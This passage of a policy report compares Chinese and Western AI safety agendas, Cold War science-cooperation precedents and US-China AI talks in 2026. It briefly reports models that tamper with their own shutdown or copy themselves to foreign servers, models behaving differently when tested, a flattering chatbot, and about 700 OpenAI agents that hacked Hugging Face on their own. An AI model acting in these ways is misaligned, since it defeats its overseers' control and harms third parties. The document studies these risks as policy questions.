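"Alignment" also covers different problems in the two agendas. For many Western researchers, the central problem is a capable system that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. TC260 includes that problem but also warns that false or biased training data can harm a model's alignment with values and make it produce illegal information. Illegal information in China includes some political speech, so alignment methods, like filters that block requests for help with weapons, can enforce very different rules.

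Both governments want AI models tested for content they object to. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's Fangsheng testing platform checks for violent content and gender bias as well as "public order and morality". Under the American plan, CAISI is to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

Many tests are less political. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented facts, which every government wants to reduce, as do customers. Tests for these problems would be a good place to start if Chinese and Western institutes tried, as Zhou suggested, to recognise each other's results.

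"Control" may be the most misleading term the two sides share. In Western technical research, AI control means keeping a system safe even if it works against its operators. Many people in China seem to think first of the state's power over companies and networks. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible.

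The Chinese state can shut down a data centre at home faster than most governments could. But a blackout would cause enormous damage and do little about a model that had already copied itself to servers abroad. TC260's examples of models that tampered with their own shutdown suggest that at least some Chinese officials see why technical research is necessary. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. This work is close to what Western researchers mean by control, though most of it would also be useful against ordinary faults.

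China and the United States use "supply-chain security" to refer to different dangers. For TC260, a major danger is that another country cuts off chips or software, while Washington is often concerned that the chips or software come from China. Progress for one side can look like a threat to the other, so the topic is a poor candidate for a shared agenda despite the similar wording.

### What researchers publish

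Concordia AI regularly counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable general-purpose models. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share of them. EconoTimes reports Concordia's later counts as about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Concordia now counts 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

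The number of papers has therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years. This comparison is rough, because the later figures are for single months and researchers often release papers around conference deadlines. AI research as a whole is also growing, so safety's share may have risen much less. But neither factor is likely to explain all of such a large increase.

Chinese AI safety research covers topics familiar from Western work. By 2024 Chinese researchers were studying machine unlearning, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and ways to test models for power-seeking. More recent papers cover safer protein models and measure how well agents can copy themselves, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Others deal with agent security and interpretability. A list of topics doesn't show how many people work on each, so Chinese researchers could still spend most of their time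 on different problems from Western researchers.

The best-known figures comparing countries come from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It estimated that about 40% of AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022 had an author at an American institution and about 12% had one at a Chinese institution. The Observatory defines AI safety more broadly than Concordia does, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The Chinese share may also have changed a lot since 2022.

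Co-authorship data have the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead. But they exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. The finding covers the years before most of the current rivalry over AI and before this year's NeurIPS dispute, so it does not show that collaboration is healthy now.

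Collaboration was also limited to begin with, as most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The figures are based on where authors work, so a Chinese student at Berkeley counts as American. That student may do more to connect the two research communities than a formal joint project, but the data would not include that connection.

### Are the agendas converging?

Reading the Chinese frameworks in order gives the strongest case for convergence. An expert quoted by China Daily said the 2025 version aligned further with international norms, but the newspaper is state-run, and the changes in the text are better evidence. TC260 went from saying that a dangerous future couldn't be ruled out to describing particular behaviours that Western testers also worry about. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory included humanity's long-term survival among the framework's aims, alongside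 national security and social stability (China Daily, 2025).

The host of the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and, in *Nathan Goes to China*, also argues against the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. A visitor who attends safety events will mostly meet people who care about safety, so the trip is weak evidence about the government or industry as a whole, though it does refute the strongest form of the claim.

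Chinese and Western documents could be similar without either side having influenced the other. Officials on both sides read about the same incidents, and a model that breaks out of a test would worry either of them. The Western agendas have also moved closer to what a Chinese cybersecurity committee would have chosen anyway, because the American and British institutes now concentrate on security. If this shift is the main cause of the similarity, the agendas may keep converging on cyberattacks and agent security without getting any closer on loss of control.

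Chinese companies' limited publication of safety results could support the view that the two agendas are alike only on paper. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to the model, and only nine had that result available by the time of release.

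The figure is bad, but the companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The figure also goes back to 2021, when developers in all countries published few such results, and gives a minor release the same weight as a company's best model. It can't show how large the difference between the countries is without the same count for American developers. A count of each company's most capable models from the past year would be much more useful.

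There are also signs that Chinese institutions take loss of control less seriously than the framework suggests. One major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Consistent with this ranking, it tested coding models for safeguards against use in cyberattacks and found that most lacked sufficient ones. A national standard on responding to AI emergencies also mentions frontier risks only briefly.

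Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow AI development as "fearmongering". This does not necessarily mean that China opposes safety research, since a government can want that research and still oppose a slowdown that it suspects would preserve a rival's lead. President Trump also rejected the idea of slowing down. The criticism that safety commitments exist only on paper applies to Washington as well, since its plan for interpretability and control research came without a budget.

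Some of the convergence therefore goes beyond paper commitments. Chinese researchers are writing many more safety papers, and regulators are turning parts of the framework into standards. Convergence on agent security and cyber misuse looks real, partly because companies and security agencies want that work regardless of what other countries do. Chinese and Western officials increasingly describe the same danger from loss of control, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state funds much research on it.

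Outside money could make a large difference to safety research in China, but it is hard to provide. A foreign foundation must either register an office there or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino thinks the rules for non-profits and the way funding works favour established institutions. A university group in Beijing that studies whether models deceive their testers may therefore depend on the state staying interested in the subject from one version of a framework to the next.

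## Earlier international science programmes as models

Supporters of joint research on AI safety often point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists pooled data, ran an institute together and eventually measured each other's nuclear explosions. Those programmes, along with two large civilian projects in physics and genetics, help show which arrangements survive disputes between governments.

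### The International Geophysical Year

During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists measured the earth, the oceans, the atmosphere and the sun on a common timetable. The idea came from a dinner party in Washington in 1950. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, set up a special committee to run the programme. At first 46 countries agreed to take part, and 67 had joined by the end, according to the National Academies' *Forging the Future of Space Science* (2010).

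National committees drew up their own plans, and participants at the special committee's conferences suggested additions. Governments mostly paid for their own stations and expeditions. The results went to World Data Centers. *Doing Things with Data*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, is about the centers' free and open exchange of data. The United States kept one full collection, the Soviet Union kept another, and several other countries shared a third, so neither superpower could shut the other out. Geophysicists also had a strong reason to share, because storms and magnetic disturbances cross borders and scientists can explain very little with readings from half the planet.

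Satellite data were harder to share, because both superpowers launched satellites on rockets that came from missile programmes. Soviet scientists published findings but kept back technical details, including the code for reading some of the signals. American space physicists later described how this secrecy lost the Soviet Union a major discovery. Sputnik 2 carried a radiation detector, but Soviet stations could receive its signals only over a limited part of its orbit. Australian scientists recorded signals from other parts of the orbit, but the Soviet side wouldn't give them the code, and the Australians didn't hand over their recordings. In 1958 the American physicist James Van Allen used data from American satellites to discover the radiation belts around the earth that now bear his name.

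China's part in the programme ended before the measurements began. Wang and Zhang (2010), in *China and the International Geophysical Year*, use Chinese sources to explain why. The Chinese Academy of Sciences received an invitation in 1952, during the Korean War, and didn't answer it. The academy joined in 1955, after the Soviet Union, and warned that it would find it difficult to take part if Taiwan did. Chinese scientists then used the programme to win money at home. The number of weather stations taking part rose from five to 90. According to Zhu Kezhen, who led the Chinese committee, the foreign currency for new instruments came to more than twice what the previous government had spent on all scientific research in a year.

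In late 1956 the US State Department prompted the Nationalist government in Taiwan to apply. The organisers felt unable to refuse, since Taiwan belonged to the international council. As a compromise, they offered to drop the word "national" from the list of participants and to enter two Chinese committees, one under "Peking" and one under "Taipei". Zhu wanted to protest without leaving, but China's foreign ministry insisted on withdrawal, and China withdrew.

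Chinese stations kept taking measurements, and some of their data reached the centre in Moscow. But nobody abroad was waiting for the results, and compiling them soon became less urgent. Monthly weather reports stopped after September 1957, and reports on earthquakes and magnetism never appeared. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that this might have happened anyway. They think the political damage may have mattered more, because the affair weakened the Chinese scientists who had argued for working with the West. The NeurIPS dispute may have put some Chinese AI researchers in a similar position.

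The programme still achieved a great deal without China. Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026) credits it with launching the space age and leading directly to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserved the continent for peaceful research.

### An institute for uncontroversial problems

The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had a similar dispute over East Germany but found a way round it. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, recounts the negotiations from the American side. McDonald worked at the institute and considers the negotiations a success, but also describes the institute's failures in detail.

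President Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed an East-West institute in 1966, as one of several attempts to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It would study problems that all advanced economies shared, such as pollution, hospitals and traffic. The Soviet Union wanted East Germany to take part, but West Germany opposed giving East Germany equal standing in international institutions. The Soviet delegation missed an important planning meeting in 1968 amid this dispute. The negotiators resolved it by making the institute nongovernmental, so that an East German body could join without any Western government having to recognise East Germany. Scientific organisations from 12 countries signed the charter in 1972.

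The institute's first director, Howard Raiffa, toured the members' capitals to collect research proposals. No project had everyone's support, so Raiffa chose a set with something for each member, much as the Singapore Consensus has room for every contributor's topic. The members had already excluded military and strategic subjects. Raiffa also favoured long-range problems, in which governments seemed less likely to interfere, and kept a group working on mathematical methods as a fallback in case they did. In 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on topics such as the economics of deep-sea mining, because diplomats were negotiating the law of the sea.

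The institute did no secret research, so there was little for spies to find. Members from the Eastern bloc and Japan at first wanted to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a disclaimer that the authors spoke only for themselves. The Singapore Consensus carries the same kind of disclaimer.

Under the financial agreement of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of the budget and the other members would share the rest. This made the institute very dependent on two governments. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the US National Science Foundation's budget for international programmes, and the foundation chose to stop paying for IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress disagreed and restored the money. The administration cut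 it again the next year, adding national security as a reason, and Congress deferred to the president on that point. A British magazine had recently accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying. The official denied it and then resigned. When the White House confirmed the withdrawal in March 1982, it also mentioned martial law in Poland.

The complaint about reciprocity arose because the United States led the world in systems analysis. McDonald writes that important people on both sides expected the Soviet Union to learn from the Americans and thought everyone would benefit. Johnson's advisers had accepted what Bucknall and colleagues call a differential advantage for the rival, but Reagan's advisers did not, although the research had hardly changed.

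The institute's nongovernmental status then helped save it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* describes how the Academy took over the American membership and raised private money for it. The Academy raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57% of the American dues. The Soviet government nearly left as well. The Royal Society ended British membership, citing the American withdrawal and the research plan's lack of intellectual merit, though it later retracted the second reason. The systems scientist Donella Meadows wrote that Reagan had persuaded Margaret Thatcher to leave.

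From 1984 the US government would consider paying for individual projects, but each proposal took 14 or 15 months to review, partly because of security clearance. The government restored full support only after President George H. W. Bush wanted research on climate change and officials no longer saw a security problem.

The institute had been working on climate for years by then, and held a conference on it in 1978, according to IIASA (2017). European governments used its computer model of acid rain when they negotiated limits on sulphur pollution in the early 1990s. By that time the council no longer avoided research relevant to negotiations. Uncontroversial topics had helped the institute get started, but some of its most useful work was on subjects it would once have considered too political.

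### Publishing everything

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Member governments pay roughly in proportion to their national income and approve the overall programme, while physicists propose the experiments. Soviet physicists worked with CERN during the Cold War. Americans, Russians and Chinese later contributed to the Large Hadron Collider, where researchers discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

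Rules that remove most objections about secrets don't protect researchers when other governments want to isolate their country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse on 30 November 2024, which affected about 500 people at Russian institutions. Russia had never been a member state, so its departure did not endanger the budget. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow, and Ukrainian scientists criticised this decision.

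The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, divided the human genome among about twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China, and had no central laboratory. American government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it. China joined in 1999 and took on about 1% of the sequence. The task was enormous but easy to divide and check, since the planners could specify how many letters of DNA they wanted and how many errors they would accept.

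In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that the sequencing centres should put longer stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, where an earlier American policy had allowed six months. They also agreed not to seek patents on the raw sequence. Some officials in Germany and Japan would have preferred to give their own companies a head start, but a country that insisted on this risked losing its place in the project.

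The rule bound only the project's members, so a company could benefit from the open research without following it. In 1998 a new American company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome faster and sell access to its data. Celera could use everything the public project released, but the project could not freely use Celera's results. The competition made both sides work faster, and they announced their drafts together in June 2000.

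The American agencies reserved 3% to 5% of their genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and they spent the money. This share was much smaller than the third of AI research spending that the Ditchley signatories wanted for safety.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

The next two cases are closer to AI safety because the rivals shared ways of making a dangerous technology safer. The first is Permissive Action Links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials explained the general idea in speeches and at meetings with Soviet experts, but did not hand over the devices or detailed plans.

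The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why some such transfers succeed and others fail when the motive is just as strong. He argues that the outcome depends largely on how complex the technology is. Soviet engineers could build a simple lock once they knew the principle. More advanced safety systems are closely tied to the design of the weapon, and much of the knowledge needed to build them comes from experience and is hard to write down. To pass it on, engineers have to work together for a long time, with enough trust to do so without revealing too much.

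American and Russian scientists had built up trust by the 1990s and worked together to secure Russian nuclear material. American officials were much more reluctant to help China with locks for its weapons, because by then the technology could reveal more about American designs. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began technical exchanges in 1994, but these ended a few years later amid accusations of Chinese spying.

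AI safety methods also vary in this respect. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter is fairly simple, and a developer in another country can use it after reading the paper and the code. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it useless takes much more experience, and an engineer who taught a rival to do this well would probably also teach the rival a lot about training models in general.

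RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two conclusions from the nuclear locks. The first is that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. The second is that Washington should take care not to advance Chinese AI while making it safer, and might do better to discuss risk management or incident reporting rather than technical matters. These conclusions are in tension, because talks limited to those subjects would build little trust between the engineers who might one day have to solve a technical problem together.

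### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not come into force until 1990, largely because the two countries couldn't agree on how to measure each other's explosions. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred to measure seismic waves, which instruments can detect from far away.

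In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. Together they decided to test methods for measuring explosions on two nuclear detonations, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second that September at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Teams from both countries measured each explosion on site with their own equipment and discussed the results.

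The US government went into the experiment favouring one method. In a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), it called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information needed to accept the method. But the Soviet team didn't have to rely on American claims, because it could test CORRTEX on an explosion it had prepared itself.

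Both sides also had secrets to protect. Cables near a nuclear device can pick up signals that reveal something about its design, so the engineers used equipment that blocked signals they didn't need to measure the explosion. In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment had solved the measurement problem, but the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, so the treaty came too late to limit many tests.

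Participants thought the personal contacts mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to communicate with American nuclear physicists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, agrees in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs*. He visited the laboratory's Russian counterparts in February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The scientists drew up a long list of joint projects, including work on preventing theft and unauthorised use of weapons. Hecker heard that White House staff threw the list in a waste-paper basket. The US government at first approved only basic science, but the laboratories eventually worked together in nearly all the areas on the list.

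These accounts come from people who enjoyed the work and wanted it to continue. The thaw in relations that made the experiment possible would have made later projects easier even if the experiment had never taken place. Still, those projects required scientists who knew whom to call, and before 1988 the Americans had only glimpsed their Soviet counterparts at conferences, where the Soviets hid which laboratories they worked for.

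The cooperation lasted nearly a quarter of a century and had almost ended by the time Hecker wrote. Both governments celebrated the experiment's 25th anniversary in 2013. Neither marked the 30th in 2018, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, although veterans in Russia and the United States exchanged letters.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

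The biggest difference is probably that private companies now build the most advanced systems. In 1988 the two governments owned the bombs, the test sites and the laboratories. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement for the experiment on 30 May, and the first explosion followed 11 weeks later. An equivalent experiment on a leading AI model would need a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba to open its data centre to a competitor's government. Governments can put pressure on companies, as the American order to Anthropic showed, but they would find it harder to get a company's engineers to help a foreign team willingly.

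Celera is therefore a better precedent for AI than the weapons laboratories. A public programme can require the researchers it pays to publish, but AI companies have far more money than any public safety programme, so they can decline its grants, use its published results and keep their own private. This is less of a problem for safety research than it was for the genome, because the public still gets a safer model when a company uses a publicly funded filter and shares nothing in return.

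AI safety research can also make AI more capable. The older programmes carried some of the same risk, since better measurements of the earth's shape and gravity helped both superpowers aim their missiles. But scientists could usually publish their measurements and keep the missile designs secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful, so a country that shares the technique shares both gains.

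Progress in AI is also very fast compared with the time these programmes took:

| Programme | Beginning | Milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Geophysical Year | Idea, 1950 | First measurements, 1957 | 7 |
| IIASA | First proposal, 1966 | Charter, 1972 | 6 |
| Nuclear test treaty | Signature, 1974 | Entry into force, 1990 | 16 |
| Human Genome Project | Official start, 1990 | Declared complete, 2003 | 13 |

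A limit on computing power would become outdated much faster than the 150-kiloton limit, which meant the same in 1990 as it had in 1974. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, the rate cited earlier, it would halve nine times during six years of talks. A developer could then match the original performance with about one five-hundredth of the computing power.

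The delays were mostly political, though. Once Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to hold the verification experiment, their scientists designed it and carried out the first explosion in about eight months. Rivals could organise a small technical project on AI at least as quickly if their leaders wanted it, but they probably couldn't found an institute or ratify a treaty in that time.

AI safety is also harder to measure than the yield of a nuclear explosion. Two teams that measure the same explosion should get similar answers, but two teams that test the same AI model can reach different conclusions because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Agreement between rivals on a test score would therefore settle much less than agreement on an explosion's yield.

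### What AI researchers could borrow

The data rules carry over well to research that rivals can safely publish. The Bermuda rule worked partly because it was simple enough for anyone to see whether a centre had kept to it. Researchers working on data filters could adopt a similar rule and release new versions and their error rates by a fixed deadline. They could also keep complete collections in more than one country, as the Geophysical Year did. Participants would need to agree on exceptions, such as weapons tests and unrepaired flaws, before the work began.

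They should also agree to share whatever others need to interpret the data. The Australian recordings of Sputnik 2 were of little use without the code. A score from an AI test is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use.

Separate budgets would also suit AI safety research. China's withdrawal from the Geophysical Year deprived other countries of data but did not reduce their funding. When the US government stopped paying for IIASA, it endangered everyone's research. Rivals would therefore do better to pay their own teams to study an agreed problem than to pay into a common fund. Teams that work apart get to know each other less well, however, and the veterans of 1988 valued those contacts most. Regular meetings could make up for some of this at little expense. Each government could also copy the genome agencies and reserve a fixed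 share of its own AI budget for safety.

The most promising feature to borrow is the narrow, measurable task. American and Chinese engineers could run a small AI verification experiment, with one training run in each country. The host would declare how much computing power the run used, and both teams would estimate the total with their own sensors and compare results. If they trained a small model of an old, public design on public data, there would be almost nothing to steal and no gain in capability, which would largely answer RAND's concern about technical cooperation. The first round would test whether the two sides' instruments agreed when nobody was cheating, and later rounds could let each team try to fool the other's.

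A nongovernmental form like IIASA's would give less protection today than it did in 1982. It still helps somewhat, since American researchers kept working on the International AI Safety Report after their government stopped backing it. But the American Academy was able to take over the IIASA membership because the White House had agreed not to oppose the move. Export controls and sanctions now apply directly to individual researchers and universities, so a government that opposed an AI project could stop much more of it.

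The disputes that most damaged these programmes were over Taiwan, Poland and Ukraine, and had little to do with the research. Scientists can't prevent such disputes by choosing a better topic, but they can divide a project into short stages and publish after each, so that the completed work remains useful if a government ends the project.

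## What governments and institutes did after the agreements

Since the first Singapore Consensus meeting in April 2025, AI safety institutes have tested systems together, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and Singapore has suggested a UN convention. Some of these steps share people or topics with the Consensus, but others have no clear link to it beyond coming later, so it should not be credited with all of them. The steps also differ in how much work they take. A joint test requires staff and computing power, while a minister can make a statement quickly. Research funding is the most direct sign that someone is acting on a research agenda.

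### Joint tests by safety institutes

The largest joint tests come from the network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name no longer includes "safety" either.

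The network ran its first two joint tests before the Singapore Consensus existed. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore's institute led others in testing two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI system that scored the answers was also more reliable in some languages, so people had to check its scores.

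The third test, on AI agents, came in July 2025, two months after the first edition of the Consensus. Singapore's institute led the part on data leaks and fraud, and the British institute led the part on hacking. They took their tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. This is close to what the 2025 edition recommended, but the institutes were already moving in that direction. The committee in Singapore had also used the British institute's list of research problems for its draft, so the institutes probably had some influence on the Consensus.

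China didn't take part in any of these tests, although the February test included Mandarin. The United States is a member of the network, but the network doesn't list it among the participants in the second or third test.

Singapore's institute, which also publishes Casper and Mindermann's 2026 text, has run a smaller test with South Korea's institute. China did not take part. The two institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as office work and customer service, to see whether the agents could finish them without leaking sensitive data. They found that an agent can complete a task and still mishandle the data. For instance, it might answer a customer's question correctly but include another customer's address, which a test that scored only the answer would miss. Twelve tasks are enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to show how common it would be in an ordinary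 office.

For its 2026 red-teaming challenge, Singapore invited people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to make generative AI apps leak data, in English and in regional languages. The apps' security was inconsistent, and their protections across languages were inadequate. Singapore's summary doesn't list the 14 countries, so it is unclear whether China was among them. Chinese participants joined Singapore's first such challenge in late 2024.

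A similar test with China would be easy to arrange. A laboratory in Shanghai could translate the 12 tasks, run them on its own agents and publish the failure rates without revealing anything useful for building a weapon.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a year before the first Singapore text, but the talks did not lead to a regular dialogue. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders discussed a new one but, according to Lim and Kok, did not formalise it at the time. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the newly announced channels was uncertain. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, and wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

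On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. That probably helped, since a dispute over chips could easily have taken up the whole meeting.

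Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, however, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. The dialogue was to meet next by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. The agreement was thin, and in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

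The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no military agreement, only a general call by Xi to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

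Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials met the November deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether research was on the table

Research was up for discussion only in a limited sense. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither that article nor the accounts from Shenzhen mention joint projects, shared funding or the Singapore Consensus.

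An exchange on testing could still be useful. It would carry little risk if the officials discussed only procedures for running and reporting tests, but much more if they shared elicitation techniques. "Best practices" could cover either, so the risk will depend on which topics the officials choose.

Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Someone who believes this can favour an exchange on testing but still want to keep it limited.

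The alert channel raises research questions too, because the two governments have to decide what counts as a serious incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Developers in both countries use the platform, so Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning. OpenAI would have had to notice the attack and tell the US government, and American officials would have had to judge it serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing would then have had to answer and know what to do. The public statements don't cover how any of these steps would work.

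The last step can fail even in a major crisis. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the AI channel also does not involve the private sector. This is a serious gap because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does.

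Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more optimistic. Sun argues that an alert system requires only an admission that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He wants the two governments to agree on contact points and a way to classify incidents. Agreeing on a classification is much like the work on common incident definitions that the Singapore contributors want. Scientists could do much of this work before the first alert, perhaps by classifying a set of past incidents separately and comparing their answers.

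### Singapore's later proposals

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" was one of the options countries should explore. The headline of Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, makes this sound like a firmer proposal than it was. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

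In a framework convention, states first agree on principles and set up institutions, then negotiate detailed commitments later. For AI, this would let governments sign before scientists had settled on tests or thresholds, but the process can be very slow. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and its first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005.

Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to step in when they misbehave. The Singapore research agenda closely matches these needs and could give negotiators a list of technical problems to solve. Its contributors deliberately left out policy, so agreeing to the text did not mean endorsing a treaty.

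The same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most capable models. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position makes binding oversight hard to achieve, because a convention without the United States would leave out the country with the strongest models.

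Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more modest proposal a month after the UN speech. He suggested that interested countries start with a "practical and flexible approach" and launch a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

The US-China channel is for urgent warnings, while an incident-reporting scheme could help developers learn from past failures. For example, a report on a chatbot that flattered its users would be worth sharing, even though the problem wouldn't justify an urgent warning to Beijing. Countries could also exchange such reports without Washington and Beijing having to trust each other in a crisis.

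### Money tied to the agenda

The clearest link between the Consensus and research funding is still Josephine Teo's invitation to fund the projects it prioritises. It is unclear whether any funder has accepted that invitation or made the agenda a condition of a grant.

Other funding is harder to connect to the Consensus. Britain's Alignment Project began soon after the first edition and covers several of the same topics, but these were already in the British institute's own plans, so a funder could have found them without the Consensus. Even a grant that cited the Consensus would not prove its influence, because funders often look for a respectable document to support a choice they have already made. Stronger evidence would be a funder adding a topic after reading the agenda, or paying Chinese and Western teams to work on the same item from it.

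### Did the texts prepare the ground?

The table compares how closely each step is connected to the Consensus and whether China was involved.

| Step | Kind | China's part | Link to the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the international network | Joint work | None | Shares topics, but began earlier |
| Singapore–South Korea agent test | Joint work | None | Shares topics; both institutes' countries had contributors |
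| 2026 red-teaming challenge | Joint work | Unclear | Shares a host government and an interest in tests across languages |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Official talks | Full | Overlaps on testing and incidents |
| Agreement on military decisions | Statement reported by Bessent | Full, according to Bessent | Merely came later |
| UN convention | Proposal | Would be open to all states | Shares a host government and several aims |
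| Incident-reporting pilot | Proposal | Open to interested countries | Shares a host government; the 2026 edition asks for shared reporting |
| Teo's call for funding | Invitation | Not specified | Names the Consensus |

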